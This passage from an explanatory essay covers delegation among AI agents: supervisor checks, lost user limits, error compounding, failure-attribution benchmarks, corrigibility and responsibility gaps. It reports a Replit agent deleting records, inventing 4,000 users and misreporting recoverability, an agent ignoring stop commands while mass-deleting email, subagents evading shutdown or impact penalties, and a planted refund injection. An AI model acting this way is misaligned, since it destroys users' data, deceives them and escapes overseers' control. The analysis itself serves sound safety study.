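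The supervising model makes a second check when the subagent returns its results. It reviews everything the subagent did, because a subagent with a harmless assignment may have read a web page that contains planted instructions. If the model finds a problem, it still passes the results to the orchestrator but attaches a warning, since withholding them wouldn't undo anything the subagent had already done.

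In the branch example, the supervising model has three chances to catch the mistake. At the hand-over, it has the user's words but no command yet, only a sentence about old branches. When the subagent proposes the command, the supervising model can see the command but may no longer have the user's words. When the subagent returns, the full history is available, but the branches are gone. The error rates Anthropic published in March don't show separately how well the hand-over and return checks work.

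### Orders that nobody questions

People in organisations carry out many instructions without thinking about whether they should. Management theorists call this range of instructions the zone of indifference, and Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. A model's safety training and system instructions set its zone of indifference, and the model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule.

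Programmers delete old branches all the time, and doing so breaks no rule. It was wrong here only because of facts about this user and this team. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such mismatches spread more easily as chains of delegation grow longer, because each agent can pass an order along as an "unthinking router". They also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in rank and experience make people communicate badly. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give an incomplete instruction, and the junior person may hesitate to object. Models trained to be agreeable may also hesitate to object.

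The proposed remedy, "dynamic cognitive friction", is for an agent to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. The subagent might have asked whether to include the branches that other people had recently changed.

It is hard to decide how often subagents should object. If every subagent questioned every assignment, users would face the same excess of prompts that led them to stop reading approvals. The question also has to reach someone with the authority to answer it, but a subagent in Claude Code can normally send it only to the orchestrator, which might answer with another guess.

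### Approving the task, the operations and the outcome

A person can approve an agent's work at different levels, and approval at one level doesn't carry over to the others. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) distinguishes the task a user requests, the individual operations an agent performs, and the outcome they add up to. A record might show that a user gave 47 approvals without showing the outcome.

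Suppose the subagent had asked the user for permission before deleting each of 47 branches. The user might have found each request reasonable and still been shocked by the final state of the repository, which nobody would have approved.

Huang's main example is an entrepreneur who used Replit's coding agent to build a product on top of a contacts database. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told the entrepreneur that the data couldn't be recovered. Huang attributes this to a series of individually plausible operations that nobody checked as a whole. But the entrepreneur had set limits and written the important ones in capital letters. Checking each operation against those limits could probably have stopped the deletion.

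In another of Huang's cases, an agent lost the user's limit partway through its work. A researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It ignored the stop commands that the researcher sent from a phone and continued until the researcher manually shut down the process. This case involved only one agent, so a user's limits can be lost without delegation. Delegation creates more chances to lose them, because every assignment is a new summary of the instructions.

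Huang favours having the user approve the desired end state before work starts. For the branch cleanup, this could be a list of branches to keep. Huang also argues that if nobody can formally specify the outcome, the user has granted a "license" rather than defined a task. This standard would exclude a lot of useful work, such as open-ended research, where the user can't describe the result in advance. Tomašev and colleagues allow such work, but say it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

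### How small errors add up

Even when every agent understands its assignment, a long chain can fail often. If a task has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *r*, the chance that every step succeeds is *r*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, that chance is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. At 95% reliability, it is about 36% for 20 steps.

If each of the 20 steps fails in 1% of runs, the overall success rate must lie between 80% and 99%. It is 80% if every failure falls in a different run, and 99% if all the failures fall in the same runs. Assuming the steps fail independently gives 82%, which is close to the worst case.

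The calculation also assumes that nobody catches a mistake. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers *n* subagents that each make an error with probability *p*, and an orchestrator that detects a share *d* of the errors. If one undetected error is enough to spoil the result, and errors are independent, then:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

If 20 subagents each have a 1% error rate, the team fails 18% of the time when the orchestrator catches no errors and about 5% of the time when it catches three-quarters of them.

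How many errors an orchestrator catches depends on what it can see. The report "removed the old branches" was true as far as the subagent could tell, and nothing in it would have helped the orchestrator detect the mistake. Later agents may not do much better. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

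An error can also become harder to correct as other agents build on it. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. These agents were peers rather than an orchestrator and its subagents, but subagents that share files could make the same mistake.

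### Single agents and teams compared

Experiments show that an orchestrator can limit some errors and introduce others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six benchmarks. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same tools and total computing budget. The unconnected agents in the table worked separately, and the system joined their results without comparing them. The figures are changes in average score relative to a single agent.

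| Task | Unconnected agents | Agents under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% |

Teams with an orchestrator beat unconnected agents on five of the six benchmarks, but clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis. That work splits into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't split as well, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. An orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

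The fixed budget put the teams at a disadvantage because each member got fewer steps than an agent working alone. A company that gives every subagent a full budget might see better results. The software and command-line benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

Kim and colleagues also report that unconnected agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text in the agents' logs. The teams' actual error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the larger figures beside its theorem, but the theorem concerns failure rates, and on its assumptions a team of four can't fail more than four times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues tested no team larger than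 four. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification didn't significantly predict performance.

A more recent experiment directly examined what happens to a request on its way to a subagent. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of books and the growth rates of economies. Some of the facts were newer than the models' training data. The subagents could search the web, but the orchestrators could not.

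| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference to the average score when the orchestrator was likely to know the subject, but lowered it by about ten percentage points otherwise. The effect varied widely between models. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate, while Qwen did better when it had to delegate in six of eight comparisons.

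Some failures came from details that the orchestrator added to the user's question. When GPT-5 was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent followed the instruction and correctly answered 2015 for the song, which gave the user a wrong answer. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about new books, it usually specified what kind of work the title referred to, and only 6% of these additions were right.

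Another case resembles the zone of indifference. GPT-5 asked a subagent for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is in fact a 2026 novel. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but didn't question the assignment, and guessed 1913.

Subagents also left out information when they reported back. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate. A single agent can detect that a source has failed and try another, but an orchestrator has only the subagent's report. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report such failures, but this helped only a little.

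These results probably overstate the problem for coding agents, whose orchestrators can usually look things up before delegating. The models tested are also from 2025. But the experiment shows that a capable subagent can't make up for an assignment that changes the question. The assignment also changed the user's request when "clean up" became "delete".

### Will a subagent accept correction?

A user who gives an agent authority expects to be able to take it back, but if the agent has created others, stopping it may not stop them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) anticipated this problem for highly capable AI. It calls a system corrigible if the system cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible agent must also preserve their ability to do this as it builds new systems, so it may create only corrigible agents.

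They study a simplified case in which an agent tries to get the highest possible score and has a shutdown button. The agent scores points for doing its job if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if someone does. Suppose the job is worth 10 points. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button, for example by hiding a fault. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Making both worth 10 removes these incentives in this simplified case.

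An agent with balanced scores still has no reason to give its subagents a shutdown button. In the simple model, the shutdown score depends only on whether the agent itself shuts down, so the agent loses nothing if a subagent keeps running. Before anyone presses the button, having one on the subagent doesn't help with the job, and it may take effort to build. The agent could obey every shutdown command itself but leave behind subagents that ignore them.

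A designer could penalize an agent for creating other agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues find such penalties unsatisfactory because the agent would still have an incentive to do what the penalty forbids, and so a reason to look for loopholes. It might build something that did a subagent's work but didn't meet the definition of an agent. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They would rather build an agent that never has the unwanted incentive, but in 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later proposed a safety layer to make agents corrigible and proved that it works under certain conditions.

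Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a related weakness in attempts to limit an agent's power. One such limit penalizes an agent for any change in its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. The agent can get around this limit by building a powerful subagent that shares its main goal, then doing nothing itself. Its own penalty stays at or near zero while the subagent pursues the goal without any limit. An appendix adds that the subagent has many ways to keep its maker's penalty low, such as stopping its maker from using any of the new resources.

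The trick works because the penalty measures what the agent itself can do. In Armstrong's analysis, a rule that an agent must keep a certain ability can still hold after the agent creates a subagent, but a rule that it must never gain an ability generally can't.

These arguments are about idealized agents that maximize only a score. Nothing suggests that the orchestrator in the branch example delegated to escape a limit. But a limit on one agent can fail to bind another even if neither has a motive to evade it. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running unnoticed after someone terminates the agent that started them.

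The harness can apply practical remedies whatever the agent's goals are. It can pass a shutdown signal to every subagent, set a time limit on each, and cap how many run at once. It can also give a subagent only some of the permissions of the agent that created it, which is called attenuation. These measures work for subagents that the harness started and can still reach. But an agent with a shell and a cloud account might start another program somewhere else, and the harness might have no record of it.

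### When the subagent belongs to another company

When one company runs every agent, it can set the rules for all of them and shut them all down. Reid and colleagues explain that this changes when an agent passes work to one run by another company. The outside agent also serves its own company, whose interests may differ from the user's. The first company usually can't inspect the outside agent's instructions or records.

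Even a carefully designed form may not preserve the user's meaning. Two companies can both have a field called "deadline" or "authorised" but define it differently. Each agent then acts correctly by its own company's definition, and neither notices the mismatch.

A change to the authority a user has delegated may also reach the agent too late. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The manager could cancel an order made within the company, but this seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

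The purchasing agent could have avoided this by checking its limit again just before it committed. Companies that deal with each other regularly can also agree on definitions, have both agents restate the terms before a deal, and allow a cooling-off period. On the open internet there may be no such agreement, and Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent as potentially hostile.

Such arrangements are still uncommon. Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, even internally, except in coding. If a hosting company's own agent had carried out the branch cleanup, the user could have stopped Claude Code with a single key, but the other agent would have kept deleting.

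## Can a failure be traced to the component that caused it?

Failure attribution means identifying which component caused a task to fail, and at which step. Researchers test this by giving a judge, usually a language model, the record of a failed run and asking it to name one agent and one step.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

The more common criterion is the decisive error, a step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a step in a failed run decisive if the run succeeds when that step is corrected and everything after it is run again. Several steps may meet this condition, so by convention the earliest is chosen.

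*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. A mistake doesn't count as the cause while a later component still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the verifier.

The two criteria identify different components in the branch example. If the orchestrator had written "delete old local branches and leave the server alone", the subagent would probably never have touched the colleagues' work, so the orchestrator's assignment is the earliest decisive error. But the failure wasn't yet inevitable, because the subagent could have checked who was using the branches and the supervising model could have blocked the command. It became inevitable when the supervising model allowed the command, so the second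 criterion identifies the supervising model. Neither criterion identifies the subagent, even though it used the branches' names to guess which were old and issued the command.

A developer can use both answers, one to fix the source of the error and the other to strengthen the last safeguard. Anyone else needs to know which criterion was used to understand what "the orchestrator caused it" means. Both criteria consider only the system's own steps. If the user's request counted as a step, the earliest decisive error would be the user's, because a clearer request would have saved the branches.

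### The first benchmark

Most work on the problem builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The tasks are questions that take several steps of research or tool use. According to Liao and colleagues, 126 runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The CaptainAgent runs average about 9 steps. The Magentic-One runs average about 29, and the longest has 130.

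The benchmark came with three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- Whole log: the judge reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the error has occurred.
- Halving: the judge picks the half of the log that contains the error, then halves that part again, until one step remains.

Repeatedly halving a 29-step run to find the step that caused the failure takes only about five decisions, but one wrong decision early in the search permanently rules out the correct step.

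None of the three worked well. Chen and colleagues cite original results in which a judge that read the whole log identified the correct agent 51% to 54% of the time and the correct step about 13% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best step accuracy at about 14%. The agent is easier to identify than the step because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can correctly name the orchestrator and still pick the wrong message from it.

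The prompts caused part of the weakness. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the guidance the human experts had followed. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the longer runs rose from 6% to 24%.

### Accuracy in 2026

Newer models do much better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with plain prompts on part of Who&When. The table compares these results with figures from Liao and colleagues for random choice, the three original methods and their own method, EMFA, which ran on GPT-4o.

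| Judge | Agent, shorter runs | Step, shorter runs | Agent, longer runs | Step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
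| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

On the shorter runs, all three original methods picked the right step less often than random choice did. The best 2026 results are correct on about half of the shorter runs and a little over a third of the longer ones. Small gaps between the newest models mean little, since Zheng and colleagues' percentages for longer runs are based on only 28 cases.

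EMFA models how an error spreads. It finds the step where the failure became visible, traces back to the earlier steps that supplied its information, and then moves forward, marking where an error entered, was passed on or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. EMFA keeps at most four candidates and uses a model to judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. In the branch example, the trace would lead from the report back through the delete command to the assignment, where "clean up" became "delete".

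Removing the search for loops lowers EMFA's step accuracy on the shorter runs from 50% to 33%. But GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain prompt scores about as well as EMFA running on the much older GPT-4o. Using a newer model inside EMFA may not improve it, since the three newer open models that Liao and colleagues tried all did worse than GPT-4o.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. It represents each step in the context of the steps before and after it, builds a representation of each agent from that agent's steps, and uses this to reassess the steps. Information about the agent is useful because a command that is normal for an agent whose role is deletion may be suspicious for one whose role is research. On 790 test runs from the TracerTraj dataset, ASCon identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the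 right step 63.3%.

The step score is higher than any in the table, but neither score carries over to other data. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon identified the agent responsible for the failure in 45.7% of cases and the responsible step in 20.1%. It was more useful as an aid to another model. When Jiang and colleagues gave its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22% to 43%.

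### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers need many failures with known causes, and the easiest way to get them is to introduce errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to some point, injects one error and lets the run fail, which yielded 12,326 failures with known faulty steps. *AgenTracer*, the source of TracerTraj, also uses injected faults, along with replays.

Planting an error in a run can leave traces unrelated to the mistake itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from one system in *Who&When Pro* and found that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in all but one. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what it says, is therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% after reading the runs.

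Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained judges given the same test lost at most 9 points. On a second benchmark, a simple classifier that saw only one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (66% vs. 48%) but much worse on natural ones (20% vs. 55%).

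Xu and Gao did not audit TracerTraj. ASCon's drop on Who&When may come from similar shortcuts or from unfamiliar agent systems. Either way, someone investigating a real accident should give more weight to the results from natural failures, which are lower.

### What a full trace adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs that record both, including each component's instructions, the earlier messages it could see and the system's configuration. When their judge had full traces instead of outputs alone, the share of responsible agents it found rose from 54% to 66%, and the share of decisive steps rose from 17% to 30%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the outputs.

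The branch deletion shows why a log should include inputs. A log of outputs alone would contain the assignment, the delete command and the approval, but it wouldn't show whether the subagent had received the morning's conversation about local branches. Investigators would need to know that to tell whether the subagent disregarded a limit or the limit was lost at the hand-over, in which case the hand-over is what needs repair.

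The judge failed to identify seven in ten decisive steps, even when it was given full traces and the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, it identified 26% of the steps. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge identified 8% of the decisive steps in the earliest third and 52% in the latest third, probably because a bad plan does no visible damage until an agent acts on it. Most of Magentic-One's failures begin early.

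A judge can diagnose failures better if it can investigate them. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave judges a sandbox in which to run code and tests on failed software tasks. The best judge agreed with human annotators almost as closely as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.83 against 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, it was sorting failures into types, which is a coarser task than finding the step that caused each one. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to defects in the task. A company that used such a judge to handle complaints might too often blame the customer's request.

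### When experts disagree

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that induced the failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. The paper attributes this disagreement to different ideas of how to do the task properly. For example, an expert who thinks an agent should search the web first will see an error where another sees a reasonable attempt to write code.

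Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, which gave the experts no set criterion and let them mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues' annotators looked for a single decisive step and reached an agreement score of 0.64 on it before discussing the cases. That is far from random, but they still disagreed on many cases.

Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs and considered 14 of them uncertain. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some answers counted as judges' errors may be defensible. In one disputed run, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, but the label can name only one of them.

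### Why a correct log does not settle causation

A log records what happened in one run, but a claim about causes also depends on what would have happened if a component had acted differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an earlier study of multi-agent failures in which missed checks were also common in successful runs. The log of the branch deletion may show that nobody checked who was using the branches, but the logs of a hundred harmless cleanups may show the same.

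To test whether a step caused a failure, an investigator can restore the system to the moment before that step, change only that step, and let the agent continue. Because a language model can respond differently each time, one rerun proves little, so Shah's method repeats the test many times. It keeps the earlier steps fixed, draws a new action at the suspect step from the same model, and measures how often the run still fails.

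In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call caused the harm, but it carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier.

Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would. This is a workable version of Chen and colleagues' criterion. If that criterion is taken literally, hardly any failure counts as inevitable until the damage is done, because a language model might always do something unexpected at the next step.

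Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects. An investigator can't repeatedly delete the colleagues' branches to see what happens, so they would need a copy of the server as it was that morning.

Ma and colleagues ran such tests on whole agent systems. Their software predicts which step was faulty, rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step, and reruns the task. With these edits, 18% of failed runs succeeded on one set of tasks and 28% on another, and the reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the predictions. More than one edit could fix the same run, and a successful edit doesn't prove that the original step was wrong, since a very detailed instruction may make up for a weak subagent.

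It is hard to restore the original situation exactly, and agreement among reruns doesn't establish that they match the original failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The experiment involved no language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so it doesn't show how often attributions go wrong for this reason.

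### When no single correction would have helped

Suppose the orchestrator asks three subagents whether a branch is safe to delete and follows the majority. All three wrongly say yes. Correcting any one answer still leaves a two-to-one majority for deletion, so no single answer is a decisive error. By the test, none of the votes caused the deletion, even though together they produced it.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern addressed such cases in 2004 with a measure they called the degree of responsibility:

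degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the component decisive. If the component is already decisive, *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. If it played no part in causing the outcome, its degree is 0.

| Vote for the wrong answer | Subagent | *k* | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | each of the three | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 1 | each of the two in the majority | 0 | 1 |
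| 2 to 1 | the one that voted correctly | none | 0 |

In the unanimous vote, a subagent could have changed the result only if one other subagent had also changed its answer, so *k* is 1. When the vote is two to one, either member of the majority could have reversed the result alone.

The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill. Shah instead uses Shapley values, which add up to the total effect. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution across all the combinations of other components that might be in place. If a corrected vote is always right, each subagent gets 1/3 after the unanimous vote, while each member of a two-to-one majority gets 1/2.

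Both measures depend on which components the investigator lists. Suppose the three subagents all relied on the same wrong date from the Git server. Correcting that date would have changed all three votes, so the date has a degree of 1, while each vote has a degree of 1/2. An investigator who listed only the subagents would miss the date. They would also miss a shared underlying model, which matters because models often make the same mistakes.

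The original accident involved no vote. Correcting the assignment, the delete command or the approval alone would have saved the branches. Each therefore has a degree of 1, which gives no reason to single one out.

### From cause to answerability

Git also has a degree of 1, since the branches would have survived if the server had refused the command. But Git did what it should do with a valid command from a valid login. So a component can cause a failure without being at fault. Judging fault requires a standard for what the component, or the people behind it, should have done.

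Some attribution methods already assume a standard for what each component should have done. Chen and colleagues blame a verifier for missing an error only because checking was its job. Liao and colleagues' judge follows preset rules for dividing responsibility between the agent that writes a plan and the agent that executes it. These rules are sensible for debugging, but if a developer presents the result in a dispute, it may look like a neutral finding about causes when it partly reflects the developer's own view of who should have done what.

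Attribution is most useful for showing what would have prevented the harm, and therefore who could have prevented it. Suppose a subagent deletes branches on a server after being given a task without the user's full conversation. If it leaves the branches alone in reruns that include the full conversation, the hand-over made the difference, and the supplier of the harness should explain why the conversation was left out. If it still deletes them, the missing conversation does little to excuse the deletion. A full trace can also clear a component by showing that it never received the information it supposedly ignored.

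Tracing a failure to a component doesn't identify the person or company responsible. One supplier may have built the orchestrator, the subagent and the supervising model, and which of them failed would then matter to its engineers but hardly to the affected colleagues. Attribution limited to the agents' steps would also miss two other causes: the employer gave the agent a login that could delete any branch, and nobody set the server to protect branches in use. Whether anyone deserves blame for those decisions is a separate question.

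On longer runs, even the best judges in these tests name the wrong step more often than the right one, so their answers can guide further investigation but are a weak basis for penalizing anyone. Reruns are better evidence, but they require the harness, the same version of the model and a copy of the environment. The developer usually controls the first two and may be the party under examination. Signed records of who delegated what could make the log harder to dispute, but the colleagues would still need someone else's cooperation to test what caused their loss.

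## Does dependence leave a gap in moral responsibility?

If a human assistant had deleted the colleagues' branches without checking who was using them, the team would have blamed the assistant. Because a subagent did it, everyone involved has an excuse. The user never saw the command, the employer only supplied a login, and the developer had no part in this particular request. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for the harm they do. The argument has five steps:

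1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So they aren't responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Ordinary machines don't raise this problem, because their behaviour is known in advance. Someone who uses a machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour,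 and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings while in use.

Matthias says little about why the machine itself can't be responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that a machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it.

A harm can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, when signals take 20 minutes to arrive, Matthias regards it as an accident and holds that society bears the loss. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List adopts a definition by Johannes Himmelreich that explains how such accidents differ from gaps. A gap arises when something with at least a minimal capacity to act does harm, nobody else is fully responsible, and a human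 who did the same would have been responsible. In the deletion case, the subagent could act in this minimal sense, and a human assistant who did the same would have been to blame. Whether there was a gap therefore depends on how much responsibility the people around the subagent bear.

### Many contributors and a convenient culprit

Those people include the user, the employer, the server's administrator and the developer's engineers, and each contributed only a part. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The problem would remain even if AI agents became perfectly predictable.

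Thompson thought that individuals could still be responsible. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted voluntarily, and he rejected blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) adds that the answer depends on how one describes the outcome. It may be impossible to find the person who caused a massive oil spill, but easier to find who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, perhaps nobody is to blame for the whole loss of the team's work, but someone decided to give an agent a login that could delete all of it.

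Thompson accepts that after a disaster, the blame individuals deserve may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think such conclusions are too hasty and come mainly from the methods philosophers use.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had flown mostly in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. American news reports concentrated on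 the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could not tell that a dose had gone through, and the manufacturer took the blame. A user whose agent runs under automatic review is in a similar position, because they never see the delete command. If the harness had prompted the user to approve each deletion, the user would look more like the pilots, because the record would show that the user had approved every one. Approval prompts can therefore create evidence against a user without giving them much control.

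### Answering for the choice to use an agent

Someone who can't predict what a machine will do still decides whether to sell it or switch it on. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. List argues that unpredictability alone doesn't absolve manufacturers or operators. People may be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and these roles include a duty to take care before the system starts work.

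The disagreement is about how much a person must be able to foresee. Matthias dismisses statistics about a machine's reliability because they can't rule out an error in a particular case. But people are often responsible for taking a risk, such as driving with worn brakes, without knowing how it will turn out. Thompson similarly argues that executives can be responsible without foreseeing which subordinate will skip which procedure, because any competent official should expect certain kinds of fault.

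This is a good reply to a developer in Anthropic's position. The company had already logged an incident in which an agent responded to the same request by issuing a mass deletion, and it had measured how often the supervising model misses dangerous commands. The subagent could also make this mistake without learning anything after release, so the developer could have tested for it beforehand, unlike the manufacturer of a lift that changes after the sale.

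The reply is less convincing when applied to the user, who had no such log. The user was careless to give a vague task to an agent with access to a shared server, but that is a lesser fault than knowingly deleting colleagues' work. If the agent had handled similar requests well for months, the user may not have been at fault at all.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can be responsible without being at fault. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, where the people harmed can demand an explanation and a justification. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The main example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the child's parents that the accident had nothing to do with him.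 He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

Kiener also rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. He argues that two people can each be fully, though not solely, responsible for one outcome, and that even a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so much of it.

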